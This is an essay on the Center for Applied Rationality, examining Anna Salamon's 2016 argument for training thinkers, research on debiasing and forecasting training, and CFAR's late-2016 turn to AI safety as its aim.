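# Anna Salamon's "Why CFAR's Mission?" and the Center for Applied Rationality's turn to AI risk

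## What CFAR was when the post was written

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches thinking skills, mainly at residential workshops lasting several days. On 2 January 2016, Anna Salamon, one of its founders, explained its purpose in *Why CFAR's Mission?* (2016), a post on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence. She argued that the world's hardest problems, above all the risk from advanced AI, suffer more from a shortage of good thinkers than from a shortage of goodwill or publicity, and that training can help supply those thinkers. In December 2016, CFAR announced that AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, was now its explicit aim. Salamon wrote the post during a fundraiser, for a forum where many readers had already attended a workshop or given money, so she explained little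 about CFAR's daily work.

### Origins and early promises

CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute, a small AI risk research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had drawn a following with the Sequences, a long series of LessWrong essays on probability, bias and clear thinking, and with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel whose hero reasons like a scientist. CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops* traces the center's founding to staff members who were "extreme fans" of both.

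Trial camps took place in the summer of 2011. According to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the new charity first existed on paper that July as the Feynman Foundation and took its present name a year later. One argument for a separate organisation was fairness to donors. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one reader pointed out that people who gave to the institute expected their money to go to AI work, while the vast majority of people who might benefit from better reasoning would never do anything related to AI. MIRI (2012) told newsletter subscribers that a spin-off would let it concentrate on AI research and outreach.

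EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders of CFAR in 2012. Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon took over. Galef came from podcasting. *58 minutes with Julia Galef*, a 2021 *New York* magazine piece, describes Salamon as a mathematician, Critch as a research scientist and Smith, whose first name is Michael, as a maths and science educator.

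In the first public promises about CFAR, MIRI wrote that it would turn decades of cognitive science into techniques people could actually use and run randomised controlled trials of rationality's long-term effects on people's lives. It would also build a real-life community of "tens of thousands" of students, entrepreneurs, researchers, philanthropists and others. By the end of 2013, CFAR was putting more emphasis on the kind of person it hoped to produce than on numbers. *Why CFAR?*, a fundraising appeal of 28 December 2013, gave the long-term goal as creating people who can and will solve important problems, whatever those turn out to be. CFAR still wanted to reach more people through free and cheap courses, and it had helped the Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter develop an undergraduate course on rational thinking at Berkeley.

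That appeal named three qualities CFAR wanted in its community. Competence was the ability to get things done, such as following through on plans, handling social situations, and running a business. Do-gooding was the wish to improve the world and the ability to spot projects that might help a lot. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and CFAR planned to build closer ties with that movement in 2014. Epistemic rationality was the ability to form relatively accurate beliefs, especially where data are scarce, wishful thinking is tempting, or the conventional wisdom is wrong.

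People in this circle usually contrast epistemic rationality with instrumental rationality, which is skill at achieving one's goals. Galef (2013), in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*, said that CFAR mostly taught skills that underlie both, much as mathematics underlies physics and engineering. These included noticing an emotion, picturing a thing concretely, and not flinching from an unwelcome thought. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a workshop participant, praised the classes as well honed and practical in *CFAR - Second Impression and a Bleg*. But he was disappointed that much of the epistemic material had apparently been dropped, because he thought it was harder to teach and potentially more valuable for saving the world. Salamon's essay, which puts accurate belief first, reads partly as an answer to such complaints.

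### A workshop in 2015

CFAR ran seven of its standard workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015 (three in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in Boston). At each workshop, about 25 to 32 people spent about four days living and eating together at a rented retreat centre and moving between small classes. A reader of CFAR's 2015 appeal put half the fee at about $2,000, which would make the full fee about $4,000. Other recorded prices are similar. CFAR's *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* gives $3,400 for people who skipped an optional practice day, and *CFAR Workshop in Hindsight*, a participant's account of a workshop near Prague, gives $3,900 including meals and five nights' lodging, with discounts for some.

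The classes taught named techniques. A standard one was goal factoring, in which a participant lists the goals an activity serves and then looks for a more efficient way to meet them. In Galef's example, someone does martial arts for exercise and self-defence, but could get both in less time by jogging to work and carrying Mace. The participant then imagines making the swap. If giving up martial arts still seems sad, the list was probably incomplete (perhaps they also think martial arts are cool), and they add the missing reason before deciding. Participants thus treat gut reactions as evidence, and a class called "inner simulator", which opens the first day in CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, covers when to trust them.

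Double crux is a technique in which two people who disagree look together for a question on which both their views depend, rather than each reciting their case. An answer to that question would change either person's mind. Salamon mentioned a practice version in which two players with no internet disagree about how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970. In a made-up but typical instance, they might find that they disagree almost entirely because they made different guesses about how many cars there were, and then trade evidence about cars. She gave "What are the most effective charities today?" as a harder case, where nobody can look up the answer afterwards.

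By 2015 the staff were also using double crux to resolve disagreements within one person's mind. Someone who is always late and says they dislike it may have one part of the mind that wants to be punctual and another that doesn't believe lateness does any harm. The participant lets the two positions argue until they reach a single, better picture. This mattered to CFAR's account of itself because it made a problem of competence look like a problem of inaccurate belief, which suggested that one skill might underlie all three qualities in the 2013 appeal. The staff presented this as their own experience, and described the part about caring as informal and anecdotal. They still rearranged the workshop around it, teaching techniques in the first two days and using the second half to combine them and apply them to real problems.

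Afterwards participants got emails, group Skype calls, one-to-one sessions and a partner who held them to their plans. They could also join an alumni mailing list, a weekly practice evening at the CFAR office and a yearly reunion, which drew about 130 people in 2015. CFAR admitted people by application, and Salamon described its target as the product of two factors: how likely someone is to do the world some good if they think well, and how easily CFAR can help them think well. Students strong in science and mathematics scored high on both. Politicians and civil servants were welcome, and CFAR had found financial aid for several, but she expected them to be harder to help. A separate free summer camp, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), took high-school students.

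In a comment on Salamon's essay, a LessWrong reader asked why people should spend four days at a retreat centre when they learn yoga and salsa well in weekly classes. Another reader added that LessWrong users constantly recommended spaced practice while supporting an organisation that sold crash courses. Salamon replied that in its first months CFAR had tried one-hour classes, three-hour classes and day-long events without an overnight stay, among other formats, and had kept experimenting since. She said that participants at residential events gave much higher answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, to the question "are you glad you came?" They also seemed to the staff to take on the way of thinking more deeply and to become franker as the days went by, even asking whether they wanted to stay in their careers at all. The staff, in turn, learned more per hour from people they lived alongside. She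 conceded that she would have picked a different format for memorising facts.

This is decent evidence that people preferred the retreats, but much weaker evidence that they learned more there. A pleasant venue, good company and a fee of several thousand dollars all raise a "glad you came" score however good the classes are, and Salamon cited no comparison of what people in the different formats could do some months later. Her remaining evidence is the judgement of the instructors, which is worth something because they had watched all the formats, but they had also chosen this one.

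### The winter fundraiser

Workshops paid for themselves and contributed to everything else CFAR did, but they did not cover it. On 23 December 2015, with its winter fundraiser already under way, CFAR published a long review of the year called *Why CFAR? The view from 2015*. The drive ran until 31 January 2016, and supporters added one dollar for every two that others gave. (The match in 2013 had been dollar for dollar, on up to $150,000.)

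The accounts in the review show a very small organisation. Running costs averaged $40,000 a month, rising to $44,000 after September, and about $30,000 of that went on pay. Donations provided a bit over half of its income. The four standard workshops brought in about $123,000 after direct costs, or $31,000 each, not counting staff time. The total was $107,000 less than in 2014, because CFAR had chosen to run fewer than half as many workshops. MIRI paid another $85,000 for a summer programme. CFAR expected to end December about $30,000 down on the year and said it was further behind than at the same point a year before. It had recently failed to hire at least three people it wanted because it could not afford their salaries.

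### The view from 2015

Pete Michaud, the new managing director, wrote at least part of the review. In 2015 CFAR had aimed for what the staff called a "minimum strategic product", meaning proof that they could sometimes improve a person enough to take up important work that was short of talent. They thought the MIRI Summer Fellows Program had given them that proof. The program ran for three weeks in July 2015 and was for people with mathematical talent who might go into AI safety research. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called it a "resounding success" that had taught many participants relevant skills and led directly to several hires.

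One participant disagreed in the comments. He was not sure that anyone had gained new skills, and thought that new ideas, convictions and friends were more than enough to explain the hires. Soares replied that he was not making a claim about the typical participant, but that the programme had drastically helped a few people and at least one of the hires would not have happened without it. This may well be a good result for a programme of that price, but it reflects recruitment at least as much as training, and Salamon's argument ten days later depends on training.

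In its review, CFAR also described a goal of scoring participants' "strategic usefulness" before and after its teaching. It built the measure and began to use it, but found it unwieldy and "too interpersonally tricky" and mostly dropped it in favour of the summer programme. It had not yet checked two other goals for the year. A reader with the username gjm observed that an organisation would behave this way if the scores had come out badly, and that, together with CFAR's new closeness to MIRI, it looked a little too much like a drift from teaching rationality to recruiting for a cause. A staff member apologised for the original wording, which staff had already been discussing, and rewrote it. The rewritten account is plausible, though nothing in the review rules out gjm's reading.

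For 2016, CFAR split into two groups, Core and Labs. Core, under Michaud, would run larger and more frequent workshops. With a sales manager, it hoped to add about 1,000 alumni that year, nearly ten times its usual intake. It fell far short, since Rice and Naik found only 909 workshop alumni in total on CFAR's home page in July 2017. Labs, under Salamon, would research which skills matter most, how to detect and teach them, and whether the teaching makes any difference to people who are already very capable. The review describes Labs as coaching people who contribute to the world "in a high-end way", without specifying a field. In her own essay, Salamon was more specific, writing that Labs would "mainly" work with small numbers of people in a position to affect existential risk and would check whether its help improved their effect on the world.

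An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent ruin for humanity's prospects. The review is inconsistent about how much CFAR should care about it. Michaud assured donors that better thinking was worth funding whether they worried about existential risk, the million people dying every week, or the fact that nobody had left low Earth orbit since 1972. In the same appeal, Michaud warned that decisions in the coming months would shape the field of AI risk, and said that CFAR should get its training programmes going immediately.

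Critch (2015) showed no such ambivalence in *The 2015 x-risk ecosystem*, which ranked CFAR first for donations, with MIRI close behind. He had left a job as an algorithmic stock trader earlier in 2015 and spent seven weeks visiting organisations in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley to decide where to give and where to work. Three of the research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, had each received grants of $5 million to $10 million that year, and he reasoned that they now lacked trained people more than money. CFAR trained people on a budget of about $0.5 million a year. It had already done so for MIRI, and members of its alumni network had founded the Future of Life Institute.

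If the big research groups really were short of people, an organisation that supplied people cheaply would be an obvious place to give the next dollar. Critch did not estimate how many researchers CFAR could produce, or at what cost, so his ranking depends heavily on one summer programme and on his own judgement of the people involved. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped found CFAR and had just chosen to work at MIRI. He acknowledged that his influence at both had brought their strategies closer to what he thought would work. Salamon listed his post at the top of her essay as related reading.

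## Salamon's argument for training thinkers

Salamon's essay answers a series of imaginary questions, and the answers make five claims. The first is that the world lacks knowledge of what to do more than it lacks willingness to help. The second is that this lack of knowledge does more damage as problems get bigger and more confusing. The third is that training can reduce it, and the fourth is that recruiting people who already think well will not reduce it enough. The fifth is that a trainer should make people more competent and more caring only by improving their thinking. Her argument for the claim about recruiting is the weakest, and outside researchers have tested the claim about training the most.

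### Knowing what to do

Salamon argued for teaching thinking rather than spreading altruism or publicising a good cause. She wrote that good intentions had helped cause some of history's disasters, and that a lack of ideas and ability seemed to hold today's world back more than unwillingness to make sacrifices. People can tell a useful plan from a harmful one by thinking carefully, but not by goodwill alone.

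She made a similar point about "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The foundation Good Ventures and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were already putting very large sums into improving the world. A small donor who expects to make a large difference must therefore expect to choose better than they do, at least with the next dollar. Salamon thought this possible, because a small donor can spend far more thought on each dollar. She concluded that money was less scarce than an understanding of how to use it. In the same answer she wrote that CFAR, MIRI and several effective altruist organisations were substantially short of funds. Both can be true if there is plenty of money and it mostly goes to the wrong places, though as a fundraiser Salamon had an interest in believing this.

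A reader posting as elharo, who had taken CFAR training, thought Salamon had identified the wrong shortage. Elharo argued that many people give to a park down the street rather than to refugees abroad because they care more about people who are nearby and similar to them. In elharo's view, climate change deniers are protecting their own interests at the expense of people they don't care about, and better reasoning would not change what they do. Elharo also argued that selfishness causes bad reasoning rather than the other way round, and concluded that CFAR was "a very low-effectiveness charity".

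Another commenter, ChristianKl, replied that resisting motivated reasoning is part of what CFAR teaches, and that caring isn't enough to overcome it. For example, someone who thinks a benevolent AI would be wonderful may dismiss the risks even if they care a great deal about humanity. He added that investors in green energy lost a lot of money because they hadn't thought well about where it would do the most good.

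Elharo's objection works for problems where a decent solution exists and the people who could pay for it would rather not. It is much weaker for AI risk, where someone could be willing to give up everything and still not know which research would help. So Salamon's claim is doubtful in general but fairly plausible for AI risk, the problem she cared about most.

### Sweeping 10^25 floors

Salamon's imaginary questioner objected that even if knowledge is scarce, competence might matter more than accurate belief. The questioner pointed out that LessWrong users pride themselves on their reasoning but have a reputation for procrastinating, and that plenty of "less rational" people would be more useful in many jobs. Salamon answered with an example about sweeping floors.

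Salamon argued that with one floor to sweep, it is best to hire someone who already sweeps well. With 250 floors, an energetic and perceptive person is better, because they will stick to the task, notice whether they are succeeding and get faster. With 10^25 floors (more than a quadrillion for every person alive), neither sweeping skill nor general competence is enough. Anyone who succeeds will probably have used the foundations of science or politics to create "some totally crazy method". Because there is no such method to copy, they must work through many wrong guesses to form an accurate picture, without getting stuck in a dead end or in the prejudices of their society. Salamon still valued competence, for instance in gathering data and getting to know people who already understand part of the problem, but she thought accurate belief was necessary "in a more fundamental way".

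Salamon put AI risk in the same class as the 10^25 floors. She wrote that without epistemic rationality, altruistic and competent people would affect the risk more or less at random.

Ben Pace, another commenter, agreed that nobody can scale up old solutions to a problem of that size. He then asked for a concrete example of rationality skills being used on such a problem and for an explanation of how getting better at them would help, but the thread contains no reply.

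Her description of the search does suggest how epistemic rationality could help. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a problem has 50 plausible approaches, one of which works, and that most researchers need a year to see that an approach has failed. On average, they will spend about 25 years on failures. A researcher who can admit failure after three months will spend about six years. But this advantage depends on the right approach being among the 50. If someone still has to invent it, progress may depend more on mathematical talent or deep knowledge of the field, and CFAR taught neither. The floor example shows that ordinary competence would fail, but it doesn't show that epistemic rationality would succeed, which is harder to establish.

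### Can training improve thinking?

Salamon started with the easier question of whether people can learn thinking skills of any sort. They clearly can. Students who do mathematics with others develop what mathematicians call "mathematical maturity", which is distinct from knowing particular theorems, and programmers learn an eighth language far more easily than their first.

These are skills within one field, though, and CFAR needed something that improves judgement across fields. The evidence from college education is mixed. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes research in which social science students reasoned better about statistics in their last year than in their first, and gained more than students in the humanities or natural sciences. Years of hard technical work apparently don't produce this kind of reasoning as a by-product.

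Salamon's case for the broader skill, which she also called "sanity", rested partly on her own experience. She had gained some of it from the Sequences and more from spending time with Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, including the habit of asking what she would expect to see if a belief were true. She also noticed that very different people had arrived at similar advice. The physicist Richard Feynman and the investor Charlie Munger recommended much the same habits and were "shockingly" successful, and CFAR's workshops had turned out to resemble parts of a business degree. This is weak evidence, because people who followed the same advice and failed don't write popular books about it. The resemblance to business courses led one reader to ask, in a comment later retracted, which skills CFAR offered that those courses did not.

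Another reader, IlyaShpitser, expected CFAR to have zero effect on people, because attempts to help people generally have none. Salamon's best answer was the forecasting training developed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, because his team had tested it with random assignment.

From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in a US government tournament where volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to receive up to an hour of training. They learned, among other things, to start from how often similar events happen, to average independent estimates and to watch for common biases. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower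 is better. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones each year. Starting from similar past events was the principle most clearly associated with accuracy. Political science lessons, added in the third year, showed no such association.

A later analysis makes this look less secure. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, with Tetlock among them, used a language model to score the explanations that forecasters had written. They compared 214 trained and 199 untrained people who were new to the season in one of the last three years. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, just as the course had taught them to. Yet their accuracy was almost identical to that of the untrained group, a difference of d = 0.01. (Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations;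 by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.)

With about 400 people, the comparison can't rule out a benefit of up to roughly 0.2, but even that is well below the gain in the tournament's second year, which works out at about 0.6. The sample may explain part of the gap, because it contained only people who explained their forecasts in ten words or more, and untrained people who do that may be unusually careful. Still, people can evidently learn to reason in the recommended style without becoming measurably more accurate.

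Whether training carries over, or transfers, matters more to Salamon's argument than the size of the gain on the task that people practised. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, ran an unusually good test of it. Business students in Paris played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes that taught them, with personal feedback, to look for evidence against their own theories. In an ordinary class, with no hint of a connection, they also decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and its data showed on careful reading that the engine would almost certainly fail. Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. (That is a relative fall of 19%, the figure in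 the journal's abstract; some copies of the paper give 29%.)

The students chose their own training dates, so assignment was not random, but the difference was larger among those who had played within three days before or after the case. The training therefore carried over to a new kind of problem in a new setting, though most trained students still made the wrong choice.

The overall record is more modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of teaching students to avoid such biases, with 10,941 participants. The 41 studies that could be pooled showed an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the team could not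 tell whether the gains lasted outside the classroom. According to the University of Queensland (2025), teaching students about a range of biases helped most, which is mildly encouraging for a workshop as varied as CFAR's.

Most of these trials used students, but training can also affect professionals. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave 40 minutes of training to more than half of the people who assess national risks for one European government. Afterward, the analysts were less prone to seek only confirming evidence, both on risk questions and on unrelated ones. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement on the second test may have come from practice on the first.

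None of this settles the complaint of LessWrong readers that spaced practice beats a crash course. One-off sessions do have effects, but the largest effects among these studies come from a semester-long university class. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) studied a class in which students kept meeting the same few rules, such as ignoring money and time already spent, mixed together in new examples. By the end, they did far better than students in other philosophy courses on four of the five rules, with effect sizes from 0.91 to 2.01. The advantage remained large 16 months later (0.83 to 1.06).

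Those figures probably overstate how well the class worked, because students chose to take it, only 28 of the 113 took the final test, and each test had one question per rule in a format they already knew. But the design is close to what the critics wanted from CFAR. Salamon's own education was also more like that class than like a workshop, since she had learned from extended reading and from being around people who thought well.

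The trials also measure forecasts that events will settle, or exercises with a known answer, whereas AI risk, the kind of problem Salamon had in mind, has no known answer to check against. In the comments, Alyssa Vance asked for evidence closer to that kind of problem. She wrote that someone who teaches bridge-building can point to students' model bridges and ideally to real bridges that former students have built, and she asked for CFAR's equivalents. Salamon listed practice problems, such as estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting next year and whether five minutes' thought could reduce the total. She acknowledged that for larger problems there was "not much to point to as yet". Some alumni were running start-ups or doing research for MIRI, but she knew of no discoveries of note. After more than three years of workshops, the claim that mattered most to donors still rested on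 extrapolation.

### Why recruiting might not be enough

Salamon argued that too few good thinkers already existed, in reply to the suggestion that finding them could be easier than training them. She reasoned that people with "really huge amounts" of epistemic rationality, competence and caring would already be working on the world's most important problems, because they would have the skill to find a way to help and would care enough to take it. The number of people doing effective work on those problems is therefore an upper bound on the number who have all three qualities to that degree.

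The bound depends on how many capable people find the problem by themselves. Suppose 100 people are visibly doing good work on AI risk. If every capable person discovers the problem, there are only 100 capable people, and none are left to recruit. If only 10% discover it, there are 1,000, and 900 of them are doing something else. Recruiting one in nine of those 900 would double the field without teaching anyone to think.

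Salamon recognized this difficulty. She had come across existential risk partly by luck, and once assumed everyone else would need luck too. She changed her mind because some people reason their own way to the idea, and much of what looks like luck at one level of skill depends on skill at a higher one. So for people with high enough ability, the discovery rate approaches 100% and the bound holds. But these people don't need a recruiter, and the bound doesn't limit the number who would do excellent work once someone told them about the problem, a group that by her own account included Salamon.

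The commenter ZoltanBerrigomo objected that changing the world takes a lot of luck, so capable people may have tried and failed. He added that it also takes an ability to persuade people who respond to overconfidence and emotional appeals, and that practice in careful reasoning might make it harder to use either. AlexZ added that rationalists use strange jargon, hold unusual beliefs and learn to recoil from the fallacies that persuade most people.

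ChristianKl answered that if success needs luck, the world needs more capable people so that some of them get lucky. On persuasion, he said the most charismatic person he had met at a LessWrong event in Berlin was Valentine Smith of CFAR, who kept telling people that he might be wrong. One charismatic instructor doesn't prove much, but the jargon is fairly easy to drop. The objection about luck is more serious, because it means that ability need not produce visible results, and ChristianKl's answer to it supports recruiting capable people as much as training them.

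Salamon had a better reason for not relying on recruitment, one that doesn't depend on a headcount. She feared what might happen if publicity, political skill and good intentions grew faster than insight into AI risk. A field full of eager newcomers could settle on bad ideas and defend them energetically. She still wanted to recruit wherever possible, and in practice CFAR's training overlapped with recruiting. When a reader, Squark, asked why CFAR didn't concentrate on children, Salamon replied that adults could pay their own way, judge the classes against their working experience, and contribute sooner. If MIRI hired them now, they could improve the field's culture. She thought programmes for younger people were very worthwhile in the longer run, but they needed donations.

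### No special-case hacks

CFAR also wanted people to become more competent and more caring, and there are quicker ways to achieve that than improving their reasoning. Salamon ruled out some of these, including "random emotional appeals" to promote particular causes and other special-case hacks, meaning methods that make people more effective in ways that are opaque to them. CFAR would instead help people stay in touch with what they cared about, even when that was painful, and work out which of their aversions reflected something true about the world.

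Her first claim explains much of this rule's appeal. If well-meaning people often do harm, a person who supports a cause because of a moving speech is a liability when the cause turns out to be mistaken, while someone who reasoned their way to it has at least some chance of noticing the mistake. Salamon also wanted CFAR and its students to concentrate on one thing, because organisations that pursue several goals may achieve none of them.

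Salamon feared that teaching only accurate belief, without competence or caring, would produce "straw lesswrongers", people whose rationality applies mainly to what they say. They can find the error in anyone's statement, but they don't come up with their own ideas, lack the energy to start a company, and are awkward in live conversation. She gave Tetlock's forecasting training, taught on its own, as an example of teaching that could have this result. She thought that people who do very well use large parts of their minds, including parts that never turn into explicit statements. CFAR hoped that a deeper epistemic rationality, covering feelings and motives as well as stated opinions, would also bring competence and caring.

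Salamon called this a conjecture, held by "some of us". The controlled studies don't test it, since they measure bias and accuracy rather than energy or concern for others. Elharo's experience counts slightly against it, because nearly everything useful elharo learned from the Sequences and CFAR was about getting things done and did little to make elharo's beliefs more accurate. If elharo was right that caring comes first and honest reasoning follows, CFAR was working in the wrong order.

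The rule is also hard to apply. A reasonable test is whether a method still works after the instructor has explained how it works. Goal factoring passes easily, because the participant carries out every step. It is less clear whether a residential retreat passes. Salamon wrote that participants there felt free to ask whether they could "come to care about the world even if they hadn't been born that way". Some may have reasoned their way to an answer, while others may have picked it up from living for four days among people who admired that kind of caring. Neither they nor the staff could easily have told which had happened.

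## From any important cause to AI safety

In January 2016, Salamon described CFAR as serving "whatever cause areas may be most important" while also filling some of the gaps in AI safety. In three texts that December, CFAR instead made AI safety its aim and kept general training partly because that aim depended on it. Supporters objected that CFAR was no longer "cause-neutral", but they meant several things by the term, and CFAR gave up only some of them.

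### What "cause-neutral" can mean

A few months later, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Understanding cause-neutrality* distinguished four ideas that people had been calling "cause-neutrality". Cause-impartiality means choosing a cause by an impartial estimate of how much good it will do. Someone who compares malaria, factory farming and AI risk on equal terms and then works only on AI risk is still impartial. Cause-agnosticism means being unsure which cause is best. A cause-general investment builds something that can help any cause, such as money, which donors can move between causes, or good reasoning, which helps several causes without being moved. Cause-divergence means investing in several particular causes at once.

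By Salamon's account, CFAR remained impartial. She had picked AI because she thought it mattered most, so the January wording already allowed for the December decision. CFAR gave up its agnosticism, since it would now plan as though AI safety came first. Its teaching stayed mostly general while its audience narrowed. A class on noticing your own mistakes is useful for any cause, but if most of the seats go to machine learning students, most of the benefit goes to AI. CFAR had little variety of causes to lose, because the only cause-specific programme in its 2015 accounts was already about AI.

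### The argument of December 2016

On 3 December, Salamon (2016) announced the change in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, writing that CFAR had spent months looking for a simple, clear mission. She started from the view in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that general AI will be an enormously big deal if anyone ever builds it. She argued that efforts to make it safe suffer more from poor "collective epistemology" (how well the people involved reason together) than from a shortage of people who endorse AI safety. She concluded that CFAR should improve both individual thinking and the habits that let people think together, among the fairly small groups working on existential risk.

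Most of this repeated the January argument, but the choice of audience was new. Salamon said CFAR had looked for an extremely competent group that was already handling the problem and found none. It had found AI researchers, students and project managers who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how thinking succeeds in confusing fields. She suspected that these people could do the most for humanity's survival per dollar CFAR spent. For readers outside those groups, she suggested that bad reasoning by a scientist or policymaker might endanger them more than their own.

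One commenter doubted that people who know a lot about AI would need CFAR's help. The commenter argued that anyone who has mastered a hard field has already used their intelligence well, and that if AI safety needs philosophy, AI experts should work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics. Another reader answered with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a textbook on judgement and expected to finish in about two years. A colleague then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that no team had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish.

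The story shows that even expertise in bias doesn't prevent bias. It is also awkward for CFAR, because if knowing about a bias helped Kahneman so little, a workshop may not help a programmer much. A third commenter said that if CFAR could reliably cure such over-optimism, it could make a fortune from software companies.

*CFAR's new mission statement on our website* appeared next, no later than 10 December. A reader called owencb was broadly sympathetic but found the statement opaque and full of jargon, and was amused that nothing on the page stood out as a mission statement. CFAR has since replaced the text, and its *Mission* page now lists AI alongside bioengineered weapons and climate change as problems that human intelligence will cause.

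### Brier boosting

Salamon admitted that CFAR was tempted to spread its own opinions about AI strategy, since everyone thinks their own opinions are right. She called this "signal boosting", a term that also covered awareness campaigns and outreach. CFAR would instead do "Brier boosting", spreading general thinking skills and letting people reach their own conclusions. Her reason was that safe AI is a research problem, and "nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." If she is right, persuading people to agree with CFAR would do very little to make AI safe.

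The commenter Jonah Sinick objected to the name because a lower Brier score is better, so boosting it would make people less accurate. He also thought the score handles small probabilities badly. Suppose four people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.000001, and then it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.36, 0.98 and almost exactly 1. Saying 0.4 instead of 0.5 adds 0.11 to the squared error, while saying one in a million instead of one in a hundred adds only about 0.02, even though it is surely a much worse mistake.

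The score also depends on how the forecaster words a prediction. Suppose a basketball player has a 0.9 chance of making each of three free throws, and makes them all. The errors of three separate forecasts add up to 3 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.03. A single forecast that all three will go in expresses the same belief, but its probability is 0.9³ = 0.729 and its error is (1 − 0.729)², or about 0.073.

Sinick preferred the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, moving from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.22 to the penalty, and moving from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 9.2. The free throws add 0.32 however the forecaster words them.

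Salamon told another reader that the name was only a pun. She meant that improving people's accuracy is better than promoting almost any particular view, and Sinick's arithmetic doesn't affect that. The arithmetic would matter to anyone who tried to measure CFAR's success with Brier scores, because someone who gives an AI catastrophe a one in a hundred chance would get nearly the same score as someone who gives it a one in a million chance. A bigger problem for the distinction between the two kinds of boosting is that an organisation that announces AI safety as its aim has already told its students what it thinks, and students who admire the instructors may copy the opinion along with the skills.

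### What CFAR promised participants

Several people told Salamon that, because they cared about AI safety, they wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral so that it could attract people who would be put off by an open focus on AI. She replied on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (Salamon, 2016).

She promised that CFAR would try to give participants all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead them to the "wrong" conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed, and let participants' own values and arguments develop in any direction. More generally, it would treat people as they would have wanted to be treated when they arrived. CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if participants understood it, a principle similar to her earlier rule against special-case hacks.

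One reader illustrated the promise about information with the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat what she knows about a government policy. The social democrat will be tempted to share the best evidence for her own side, but CFAR's standard requires her to share everything relevant, and perhaps to look for evidence a libertarian would find credible.

Salamon also wrote that CFAR could not pretend to have no views. She said it was too small to pursue every opportunity without doing all of them badly, so it could not give every use of rationality equal weight or aim its workshops evenly at everyone. If AI safety was the aim, CFAR had to ask who could learn from it and would help AI safety more by thinking better. A reader asked whether this left out people in policy, management or networking who would never do technical research, and the reply was that CFAR would love to train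 them.

These are good promises, and Salamon deserves credit for stating them precisely enough for people to hold CFAR to them. But they are hard to check. A participant can judge whether an instructor argued fairly, but can't easily notice an argument or a guest that the staff never thought to include.

### The objections

The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first camps in 2011. The lawyer argued that if CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialised mainly with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to develop and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that conclusion. Even if they were perfectly honest, they would miss techniques that only people with other interests would have invented. The lawyer did not object to AI seminars themselves, but thought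 that increasing the share of CFAR's effort spent on AI risk from half to all would make the risk worse.

Another commenter defended the change because it helps people coordinate. When everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to AI safety, and knows that the others know it, they can make plans that rely on one another. An organisation that presents itself as roughly cause-neutral can't offer that. This benefit is real, but it goes to people who have already made up their minds, and the lawyer was worried about how CFAR would find out if they were wrong.

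Salamon's promises don't fully answer the lawyer either, because they concern how CFAR treats participants, and the bias could enter earlier, when staff decide which techniques to develop. She gave a better answer in the announcement itself, where she said that CFAR would keep investing in a wider community of people interested in rationality and, if it had the money, run "explore" workshops to fill gaps in the subject, some of which wouldn't work backwards from AI safety.

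The lawyer also argued that nobody could tell whether the new mission was succeeding. Anyone, whether or not they work on global warming, can check the average temperature. Someone who spends ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a single warhead knows they have failed. AI risk has no such measure, and if CFAR trained the leading experts, the people best placed to criticise CFAR would have learned to see it as a source of wisdom.

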